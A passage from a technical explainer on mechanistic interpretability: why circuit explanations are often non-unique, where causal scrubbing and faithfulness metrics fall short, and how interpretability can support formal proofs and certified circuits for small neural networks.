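where I is the set of inputs and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For XOR there are 16 pairs. Take b = 00 and s = 11. Forcing "x or y" to 1 while "x and y" stays at 0 makes the algorithm output 1, although the XOR of 00 is 0. To pass, the network must give this same wrong answer after the swap.

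Even this demanding test did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues give detailed counts for two separately trained XOR networks.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Valid sets of gate labels, over all circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tested by the second strategy | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms with a perfect score somewhere in the network | 2 | 4 |

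In the first network, the two algorithms had 159 perfect placements between them. In the second network, the test ruled out 52 of 56 algorithms, but four passed.

The researchers then trained many networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. The first strategy's figures are underestimates because the search skipped the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

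*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about this work, shows how two explanations can fit one network. Its hand-built XOR network has three hidden units, which compute h₁ = x, h₂ = y and h₃ = "x and y". The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is greater than ½. One student reads h₁ − h₃ as "x but not y" and h₂ − h₃ as "y but not x", and concludes that the output unit computes "or". Another reads 1 − h₃ as "not both" and h₁ + h₂ − h₃ as "at least one", and concludes that it computes "and". The students are grouping the same arithmetic in different ways, since the output depends only on h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, which is the sum of the first student's two signals and one less than the sum of the second student's. If an experimenter forced either student's signals to any combination of 0s and 1s, that student would correctly predict the output.

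### The blind spot of causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing*, a test developed at Redwood Research, swaps many activations at once. It tests an explanation written as a diagram of steps, each matched to a part of the network. The tester replaces each part's activations with activations from other inputs that are equivalent at that step according to the explanation. The tester uses activations from random inputs for anything that is irrelevant according to the explanation. If the explanation is correct, the network's average error should not change.

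In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tried causal scrubbing on small programs built by hand, so they knew the right explanation in advance. One program adds four digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. They tested 24 explanations, one for each order of the digits. The explanation that only swapped x₀ and x₁ did as well as the correct one, but explanations with other changes to the order did worse. All 24 orders give the same total, so causal scrubbing can distinguish between extensionally equal algorithms, provided that the explanations specify their intermediate steps.

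The test checks only what goes into a step and what comes out, so it can miss how the step computes its result. Another program checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁ by computing both reciprocals and comparing them. Scheurer and colleagues tested the false explanation that this program checks, in one step, whether x₀ > x₁. The two conditions always agree on digits from 1 to 9, and the false explanation had an error of 0, just like the true one. Random labels gave an error of 0.49.

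A commenter on the post correctly pointed out that causal scrubbing can tell quicksort from mergesort, two ways of sorting a list, if the explanation divides its algorithm into several steps. This matches the result for the four digits. Causal scrubbing still can't distinguish different ways of computing a single step, however, and any explanation short enough to be useful has to leave some steps undivided. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that both causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy compare outputs without directly checking the intermediate values, and they propose axioms that require such a check.

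Averaging can also hide that an explanation gets the outputs wrong. In another example, the correct answers are the XOR of two bits, but the program returns the first bit. The false explanation is that it returns the second bit. The program and the explanation disagree on 01 and 10, yet the explanation passes because the program is wrong half the time both before and after the swaps, though not on the same inputs. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the error on each input separately, which would expose this mistake but not the hidden reciprocals.

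### Evidence from larger networks

Toy networks may exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results might not carry over to language models, but say that anyone who believes they don't should show why. Their own evidence is mixed. Training one network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. But larger networks had more explanations. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

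In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026), Yavuz looked for alternatives in pretrained language models with roughly one to two billion parameters. The test questions took two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the first step's answer (Simba, in this example) to the second's (Scar). Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

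Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference on its own. This was much more common when the model had a slight preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a strong one (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight and strong after seeing some of the results.

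These findings mostly concern where a mechanism is, not which algorithm it follows. The effects of the individual neurons were nearly additive. If each neuron contributes a little and the model's preference is slight, several separate groups of neurons can each outweigh that preference, and those groups could all be doing the same job. Calling one particular set of neurons *the* mechanism is then unjustified, but a claim about the algorithm could still be right. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues, who found circuits in large language models that differ in structure although each closely reproduces the model's behaviour on the same task.

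The choice of intervention can matter as much as the choice of neurons. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with values from other questions had almost no effect, because those activations were nearly the same for every question. The second test therefore gives no evidence that the neurons store facts about capitals, which a reader might conclude from the first test alone.

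### Whether one explanation is needed

Stricter criteria might reduce the number of explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. That would eliminate many circuits that work only in isolation, but it wouldn't decide between the two students, who both account for every unit of their XOR network.

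We could also stop requiring a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If the purpose of an explanation is to predict and control a network, any explanation that does so may be good enough. The two students' explanations meet this standard. Both are right about all four of XOR's inputs, so our choice between them doesn't affect what we conclude about the function.

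This defence works as long as the surviving explanations match on the inputs that matter. A test can cover every input to a function of two bits, but only a tiny share of the possible prompts to a language model, and explanations that match on that share may differ elsewhere. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

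Their reciprocal program is a harmless example. For x₀ = 1 and x₁ = −1, the explanation "x₀ > x₁", which had passed the test with no error, predicts "true". The program returns "false", because 1/1 is not less than 1/(−1). A single run on this input would refute the explanation, but a tester who had thought only of "x₀ > x₁" would have no particular reason to try a negative number.

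## What does a confirmed network circuit leave unsettled about the outputs?

Language models raise the reciprocal program's problem on a much larger scale. The usual finding about them is that "this network circuit performs task T". Even when ablation experiments have confirmed such a finding, it doesn't establish what the model does on all inputs, for three reasons. The experiments cover only some inputs. The circuit leaves out the rest of the network, called the *unexplained remainder*, which may affect the outputs on untested inputs. And small errors in the account of each component can add up to a large error in the account of the whole.

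### What the finding depends on

The best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that a particular set of attention heads does this in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. They put the circuit's *faithfulness*, meaning how closely it matches the full network, at 87%. The score is

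100 × (F(Mary) − F(John)) / (M(Mary) − M(John)),

where M is a name's average score in the full model and F is its average score when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

The 87% figure depends on an input distribution (fifteen sentence templates filled with names), a patching method (average activations from similar sentences), an error measure (the gap between two names' scores) and a tolerance (how far from 100% still counts as success). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied these choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other reasonable choices gave scores below 0%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so part of the good average came from errors that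 cancelled out.

The patching method even helps define the task. Setting activations to zero destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that work that out. Replacing activations with their averages preserves this information, because it is the same in every sentence. Miller and colleagues show the same effect in a tiny transformer that they understood completely, because a compiler had produced it from a program. One connection, which carried only token positions, belonged to the circuit when they patched with zeros but not when they patched with activations from another input.

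Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) are unusually explicit about these choices in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, which keeps circuits small. For each of 20 simple tasks, they froze components at their average activation over the training text and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. A model that always gave the right completion a probability of about 86% would have this loss.

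One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. The other 32 are unexplained, even though researchers designed the network to be easy to read.

### An adder with one exception

Take a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 using circles, as in the previous section, and gives the right answer for all 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs. Now add one hidden unit with the output

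max(0, A + B − 1),

where A is 1 if the first number is 40 and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 if the second number is 90 and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 for the pair (40, 90) and 0 for every other pair. Give it a large positive weight towards the answer 0. The network now answers 0 for 40 + 90 instead of 17, and its other 12,768 answers stay the same.

The explanation "modular addition" predicts this network's output with 99.992% accuracy. If we test it on 1,000 random pairs, allowing repeats, the chance of hitting the exception is

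1 − (12,768/12,769)^1,000 ≈ 7.5%.

If the explanation held on all 1,000 tested pairs, we could say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 0.3% of pairs, which still allows 38 exceptions. We would need about 38,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding the one actual exception. Testing every pair in order would be quicker here, but we can't test every prompt a language model could receive. The accuracy figure also assumes that all pairs are equally likely. If half of a user's questions were about 40 + 90, the explanation would be wrong half the time.

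The addition mechanism works correctly even on (40, 90). It gives 17 the highest score, but the extra unit then outweighs it, so a better understanding of the mechanism wouldn't help. Ablating that unit changes one output in 12,769, so a search that excludes effects smaller than one in a thousand would leave it out of the circuit.

To see what is missing, write the network's score for an answer c on input x as

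s(c, x) + r(c, x),

where s comes from the addition mechanism and r from the remainder. If c* is the right answer, the network gives it exactly when, for every other answer c,

s(c*, x) − s(c, x) > r(c, x) − r(c*, x).

The mechanism determines only the left side. Suppose we proved that the left side is at least 5 for every input and every wrong answer. The network could still be wrong on any number of inputs. If we also proved that r always lies between −2 and 2, the right side could never exceed 4, and the network would be correct on all 12,769 pairs. A claim about every output therefore needs both an account of the mechanism and a bound on the remainder.

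### Testing an explanation step by step

Palumbo and colleagues give the most explicit standard for such an account. They divide a network N into components that run in order, and the explanation into the same number of steps. Let Tᵢ be the network's first i components and Rᵢ the rest, so that N(x) = Rᵢ(Tᵢ(x)). Let hᵢ be step i of the explanation and Hᵢ its first i steps together. The network uses activations and the explanation uses symbols, so the researcher must also supply a function αᵢ that turns the activations after component i into symbols, and a function γᵢ that turns symbols back into activations. An explanation is ε-accurate if it meets four axioms for every i, with inputs x drawn from a stated distribution.

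| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | Pr[αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(α₀(x))] ≥ 1 − ε | The explanation, run from the start, reaches the network's internal state |
| 2. Component equivalence | Pr[αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε | Step i, given the network's own previous state, reaches its next state |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | Pr[N(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(α₀(x))))] ≥ 1 − ε | Replacing the first i components with the explanation leaves the output unchanged |
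| 4. Component replaceability | Pr[N(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x)))))] ≥ 1 − ε | Replacing component i alone leaves the output unchanged |

The first two axioms compare internal states, so they can expose the false explanation of the reciprocal program if the translations must be linear. No linear function turns 1/x back into x for more than two values of x. If nonlinear translations were allowed, α could compute the reciprocal itself and hide the difference.

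To test an axiom, the researchers count how many test inputs violate it. They calculate a 95% confidence upper bound on ε using the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on an unknown proportion. The bound is always above zero, even if no test input violates the axiom.

Their main example is a two-layer transformer that they trained on 2-SAT, the version of 3-SAT with two parts per clause. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables. The network predicts whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and it was right on 99.76% of test formulas. Their explanation of the network has three steps.

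1. The first layer parses the text into ten clauses.
2. In the second layer, 34 hidden neurons check the formula against the 32 possible assignments. Each neuron responds to a few of them.
3. The output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

The researchers described the neurons in two ways. In the simple version, a neuron is active if at least one assignment on a list satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, which can also include conditions such as "but not if this other assignment works". The table gives the bounds on ε for the decision trees.

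| Step | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Check the assignments | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Combine the results | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The simple version was worse at predicting which neurons would be active (a bound of 30.9% instead of 18.2%) but better at predicting the final answer (0.29% instead of 1.3%).

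The results also depend on how symbols are translated back into activations. The researchers set each active neuron to 2, although they had counted anything above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, replacing the first two steps changed the answer for up to 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple version.

The simple version also shows that a good explanation may reveal little about a network's mistakes. The published lists for its 34 neurons together include all 32 assignments, so the explanation solves 2-SAT perfectly when run as a program. It disagrees with the network only on formulas that the network gets wrong, and it contains no information about which formulas those are. The tests of the explanation used about 80,000 of the about 10^20 possible formulas of this form.

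Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing explanation of a real network that adds modulo 113. The explanation passed every test, giving a bound on ε of 0.0335%. That bound would still allow four exceptions among the 12,769 pairs. To get this result for the middle step, they treated two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on the output. When they instead compared that step's values rounded to one decimal place, the bound on ε was 100%.

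### Errors that add up

Axiom 2 tests each step using the network's own previous state, so it ignores any mistakes that the explanation has made by then. Palumbo and colleagues work out what it guarantees about the whole. Let pᵢ be the probability that the explanation's first i steps reach the right state. The first i + 1 steps also succeed unless the first i fail, which has probability 1 − pᵢ, or step i + 1 fails on the network's own state, which has probability at most ε. Therefore

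pᵢ₊₁ ≥ pᵢ − ε, and so pᵢ ≥ 1 − iε.

With 50 components and an error of 2% each, the explanation is right with probability at least 1 − 50 × 0.02 = 0, so the bound guarantees nothing. This worst case occurs if each component fails on a different 2% of inputs, because each input then makes one component fail. If the failures were independent, all 50 components would succeed on 0.98^50 ≈ 36% of inputs, but the component tests don't show that they are independent. For axiom 4, even the weak bound requires extra assumptions, such as that every component of the network is reversible.

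Errors can also disappear before they reach the output. In the 2-SAT network, the explanation often gets some neuron wrong, but the last step needs only one active neuron, so most of these errors don't affect the answer.

To see how errors spread, the researchers damaged the first step of the explanation by replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses, this made the parsed formula wrong about 10% of the time. The bound for the whole explanation's final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. The results of the component tests of the second and third steps did not change, so only tests that ran the explanation from the start showed how the damage affected later steps.

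### Explanations on new inputs

Early experiments found that accepted explanations and simplifications often failed outside the conditions of their original tests. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They compressed the numbers that determine which tokens one attention head attends to. With four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, the two often differed, so the simplified network understated the original's accuracy. Another simplification, which made the head attend to a single token, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting and so overstated its accuracy there.

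Averages can hide failures even on the original task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the worst cases of three published circuits, using a million pairs of prompts in which the second prompt supplied the replacement activations. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's and the full model's predictions, which is 0 when the two are identical. For the indirect-object circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. In the worst case, the prompt described Sean giving a basketball to someone after going to the house with Tiffany. The full model's top answer was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them".

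Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They had paired prompts more freely than the circuit's discoverers did, which made the test harder. With the original pairing, the average fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above that average. A circuit that completes a range of years with a later year did much better on the test, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

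uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how much random testing such claims need. About 31,000 independent samples are enough for a reliable upper limit on the error that 99.9% of cases stay below. No number of random samples gives a limit for the worst case without further assumptions, because the worst inputs may be arbitrarily rare.

Recent work on larger models finds that circuits often carry over only partly between variants of the same task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several variants of each of four standard tasks, for instance with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 Small and two models with seven to eight billion parameters, then tested each circuit on the task's other variants.

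| Result | Pairs of variants |
|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one of the two circuits does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

One task is to answer a question about a box, given a description of which object is in which box. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. For completing repeated sequences, the circuits carried over in both directions for all nine pairs of variants. A circuit that fails to carry over doesn't account for the model's answers on the other variant, but those answers may still be right.

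High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit using a mix of addition problems and questions about boxes. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. It had combined parts of two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its scores.

Some explanations carry over to unfamiliar prompts. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used known mechanisms to predict whether a model would answer such prompts correctly. In the task with Mary and John, the mechanism includes a variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers ran the model on a new prompt, saved the activations that carry this variable, and inserted them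 into prompts that the model was known to answer correctly. They rated the answer to the new prompt as likely to be correct if the outputs changed as expected from the mechanism.

They scored each method by how often it rated a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. After they changed the language of the names, this method scored 0.997, while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.767. It scored best in eight of ten settings with altered prompts. It had no advantage over confidence on ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, for which researchers know only part of the mechanism. The method requires running the model on each new prompt, so each result applies only to that prompt.

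Gao and colleagues predicted a model's error from the mechanism of one of their circuits alone. The circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Because the average shrinks as the text gets longer, they predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full network did make this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

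This explanation carried over because it specified an operation, averaging, whose result can be calculated for a list of any length. The description "this circuit counts brackets" would have suggested that the model handles long lists correctly. The researchers also predicted a failure, which one run of the full network can confirm regardless of what the remainder does on other inputs. To predict that the model always closes short lists correctly, they would have needed a bound on the remainder for every short list.

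## How can knowledge of a mechanism be turned into a proof about outputs?

Bounding the remainder requires the weights that an explanation leaves out. Some researchers therefore write programs that use all of a network's weights to prove a statement about its outputs, with an explanation of the mechanism to shorten the calculation. This is a form of verification, which means proving that a network's outputs satisfy a condition on every input in a stated set.

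Such a proof inspects the algorithm to show what function the network computes, which is possible because the complete weights always determine the function. But a description of one circuit doesn't justify going from "this circuit adds" to "this network adds". To reach a conclusion about the network's outputs, the proof also accounts for every input and allows for the worst effect the remaining weights could have.

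Suppose that, in the adder with one exception, the addition mechanism always gives the right answer a lead of at least 5, and the extra unit adds 50 points to the score for 0 when the inputs are 40 and 90. A crude proof would allow for those 50 points on every pair, so it could confirm only the 113 pairs whose sum is 0. A more careful proof would use the fact that the unit adds points only when the inputs are 40 and 90, and would confirm 12,768 pairs. No valid proof could confirm (40, 90), so the exception would always be among the unproved cases, whereas random tests can miss it.

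### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked this out for a task simple enough to check in full. The task is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 small transformers on it, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, from different random starting points. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

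The head divides its attention among the four numbers. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its share by about 3.4, largely regardless of its position or of the last number in the list. The head then copies the numbers into the output scores in proportion to their shares. Given 10, 50, 20 and 30, it attends almost entirely to 50. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, it gives 50 about 53% of its attention and the three 49s a combined 47% or so, so 50 should still get the highest score.

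The rest of the network matters in close cases like the second one. Based on average figures for these networks, copying gives 50 a lead of only about 1.5 points. A direct connection from the last number to the output typically changes the scores by about 2.5 points, so it could overturn that lead.

The proofs of Gross and colleagues have two parts. One is a calculation, C, that takes the weights of any network of this design and returns a number. The other is an argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. If C returns 0.95, the network is right on at least 95% of inputs. The complete proof consists of the argument and a record of every step of the calculation. The argument is the same for all networks and comparatively short, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C.

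C ablates the unexplained parts by assuming they take the most damaging values in a range that includes every value they can really take, rather than setting them to zeros or averages. If the right answer still scores highest, it will do so for any values those parts can take.

The simplest proof runs the network on every input and needs no understanding of how it works. The next proof checks simplified inputs. For the input 12, 30, 50, 20, it keeps the largest number, 50, and the last number, 20, and lets the other positions hold only 50 and one other number from the list, such as 12 or 30. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on all these simplified inputs, it is right on the original. Roughly, this is because attention takes a weighted average, and a mixture of 12 and 30 can't do more harm than the worse of the two. The proof has to cover about 64³ combinations of three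 numbers, so they call it cubic. It also assumes that the numbers appear in the most harmful order. Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that this step needs only the insight that the network finds the answer by attending to a single number.

Even shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers. They treat all numbers well below the largest as a single case, because the head pays them little attention. They also find the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which loses information. Suppose one part contributes 0 points when the largest number is 20 and 10 points when it is 21, while another contributes 10 points when it is 20 and 0 when it is 21. The total is always 10, but adding the two worst cases gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part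 to the other before taking the worst cases.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention pattern | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |

The last column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were exactly true. Proofs that used more of the explanation left fewer dimensions unexplained and were generally shorter. Among proofs of the same length, those that simplified the attention pattern gave better bounds for networks whose real pattern was closer to the simplified one.

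The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input. However, it leaves about 787,000 inputs unproved in an average network, although the network gets only about 13,000 of them wrong. The reduction in operations is greater for longer lists. There are about 10^36 possible lists of twenty numbers, but the number of operations in the cubic proof grows with the square of the list's length, so it would rise only about 25-fold.

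Average accuracy is also a poor guarantee if a single bad output could do great harm. Gross responds, in the interview with Filan, that these proofs divide the inputs into cases and find the worst result in each. Researchers can therefore use the same method to give some cases more weight, or to try to prove that no bad input exists, although the bounds may be much worse.

### Why small errors make large gaps

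The unexplained parts of these networks do almost nothing. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. But a proof can't ignore a part just because it is harmless on average, and proving it harmless can take a lot of calculation.

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying them shows that, in the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. A proof could avoid this multiplication by splitting each matrix into a simple pattern and a small leftover, then bounding the combined effect of the leftovers without calculating it. Gross and colleagues tried this, but their error bound was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

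A rough calculation shows why. If every entry of the four leftovers is +e or −e, with random signs, and the matrices have an inner width of d, each entry of the product is a sum of d³ terms of size e⁴. Random signs mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about e⁴√(d³). If all the terms had the same sign, it would be e⁴d³, and a proof that doesn't examine the signs has to allow for that. This worst case is √(d³) times the typical case, a factor of about 181 for these networks, where d is 32, and 262,144 for a width of 4,096.

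This network is small enough that the proof can multiply the matrices. Larger networks have nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, between the matrices, and the input determines which units are active. The proof then has to consider the many possible combinations of active units, which can take as much computation as running the network on every input.

### Two accounts of one network

Proofs of this kind can also help to settle disputes about mechanisms. One dispute concerns networks that learn to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement, x, together with another, y, gives a third, x⋆y. The network receives x and y and has to pick x⋆y. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and its score for a candidate z is

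score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)),

where lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ are the weights of unit i.

Each rearrangement has a matrix, and combining rearrangements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues found that the weights of each unit in such networks followed the entries of these matrices, so they proposed that the network multiplies the matrices for x and y and compares the product with each candidate's matrix.

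In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the same kind of network. They found that each unit's weights are nearly constant on large blocks of rearrangements, called cosets. On their account, a unit is silent when a statement such as "x⋆y moves the second object to fifth place" is true. When the statement is false, the unit becomes active and raises the scores of the candidates that do not move it there.

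Both accounts fitted the weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the case to show that the field lacks agreed criteria for choosing between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations by the model accuracy that each could be used to prove.

They first looked for structure that both earlier accounts had missed. In the simplest case, it consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The matrix ρ(x) for a rearrangement x of the five objects rearranges these five vectors in the same way. For every ordered pair of vectors b and b′, the network has at least one unit with the weights

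l(x) = b·ρ(x)a, r(y) = −a·ρ(y)b′ and u(z) = −b·ρ(z)b′,

up to scaling, where a is a vector that all the pairs share. Adding up the 25 pairs and relabelling the vectors gives

score(z) = −Σ (b·ρ(g)b′) · max(0, a·(b − b′)), where g = x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹.

Here x⁻¹ undoes x, and g changes nothing exactly when z is the right answer. If the vectors have length 1, then b·ρ(g)b′ is 1 when g moves b′ to b and −¼ otherwise, so the formula simplifies to

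score(z) = constant − (5/4) · Σ max(0, a·(ρ(g)b′ − b′)),

with one term for each vector b′. The right answer has no penalty, because g moves nothing. Any other candidate moves some of the vectors. If a·b′ is different for each vector, at least one of the moves raises it, and the candidate loses points.

This account explains both earlier findings. Wu and colleagues proved that a single set of weights has the form they describe exactly when it follows the matrix entries and is constant on cosets. The earlier accounts described individual units correctly but didn't explain how the units work together.

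The new account also shortens the proof. The score depends only on g, so an idealised network that follows the formula exactly treats all 14,400 pairs of inputs alike. One forward pass is therefore enough to check it. The verifier, a program that returns a proven accuracy, has four steps.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network from the real weights.
2. Find the least by which the right answer leads in the idealised network.
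3. Find a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than that limit.

This is the same comparison between mechanism and remainder as in the adder example, with the idealised network as the mechanism. The verifier doesn't have to trust the explanation, because a false explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, which lowers the proven accuracy but never invalidates the proof.

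Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Testing every input pair took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were nearly perfect. The verifier based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and proved an average accuracy of 50.4%. It proved close to 100% for about half the networks and nothing for most of the others. A verifier based on cosets proved 0% for every network. In one example, the first verifier proved 100%, while the coset verifier found a lead for the right answer but had a much larger bound on the error. Wu and colleagues also couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix account, which treated the ReLU step as a black box.

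When the researchers inspected the networks, they found that 45 didn't fit the new account. In some, the vector a differed between units, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. For the 55 that fit, the average proven accuracy was 91.7%. The other 45 also gave the right answers, so their low bounds were due to gaps in the explanation rather than faults in the networks.

The score of 0% is weaker evidence against the coset account than it looks. Turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves choices, and the same team wrote both verifiers. Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, and that a poor bound is weaker evidence than a good one. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account can't be true, and the results supported the same conclusion as before, so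 those interventions can't establish whether the account is correct.

The new account also explained why networks learn one of the two families of four-dimensional matrices for these rearrangements much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the more common family and ten for the other, so the network needs at least 25 units for the first and 100 for the second.

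### Circuits with a guarantee

The proofs so far all depend on people who understood a network well enough to write a verifier for it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses a general-purpose verification program to prove that a circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's output on a continuous region of inputs, such as all images whose pixels each differ by at most 0.01 from a given photograph. The paper does not examine what the circuit computes.

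Verification programs normally check one network at a time, so the researchers combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. The program then checks whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than the tolerance. In a second version, which tests the choice of patching, the circuit runs on one image while all other components take the activations they would have on another, and the program checks every second image in the region.

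To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing components one at a time. The usual approach keeps a removal if the outputs still match the whole network's on a sample of images, here three. The certified approach keeps it only if a verification program proves that the outputs match throughout the region around those images. The table compares the two approaches, using the same program to check the finished circuits from both.

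| Task | Components in the network | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that pass | Size of certified circuits | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

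The certified circuits all pass because the algorithm never accepts a removal that fails. More importantly, the sampled circuits often fail, even though the regions are small and the circuits are nearly the same size. In the patching test, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed.

These figures depend heavily on the settings. On handwritten digits, 73% of the sampled circuits passed when the requirement was on the top answer's lead over the runner-up instead of the exact score. Larger regions are harder to certify. When each pixel could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits passed, and the certified circuits needed an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. Circuits that large have a sound guarantee but explain little, because they contain nearly the whole network.

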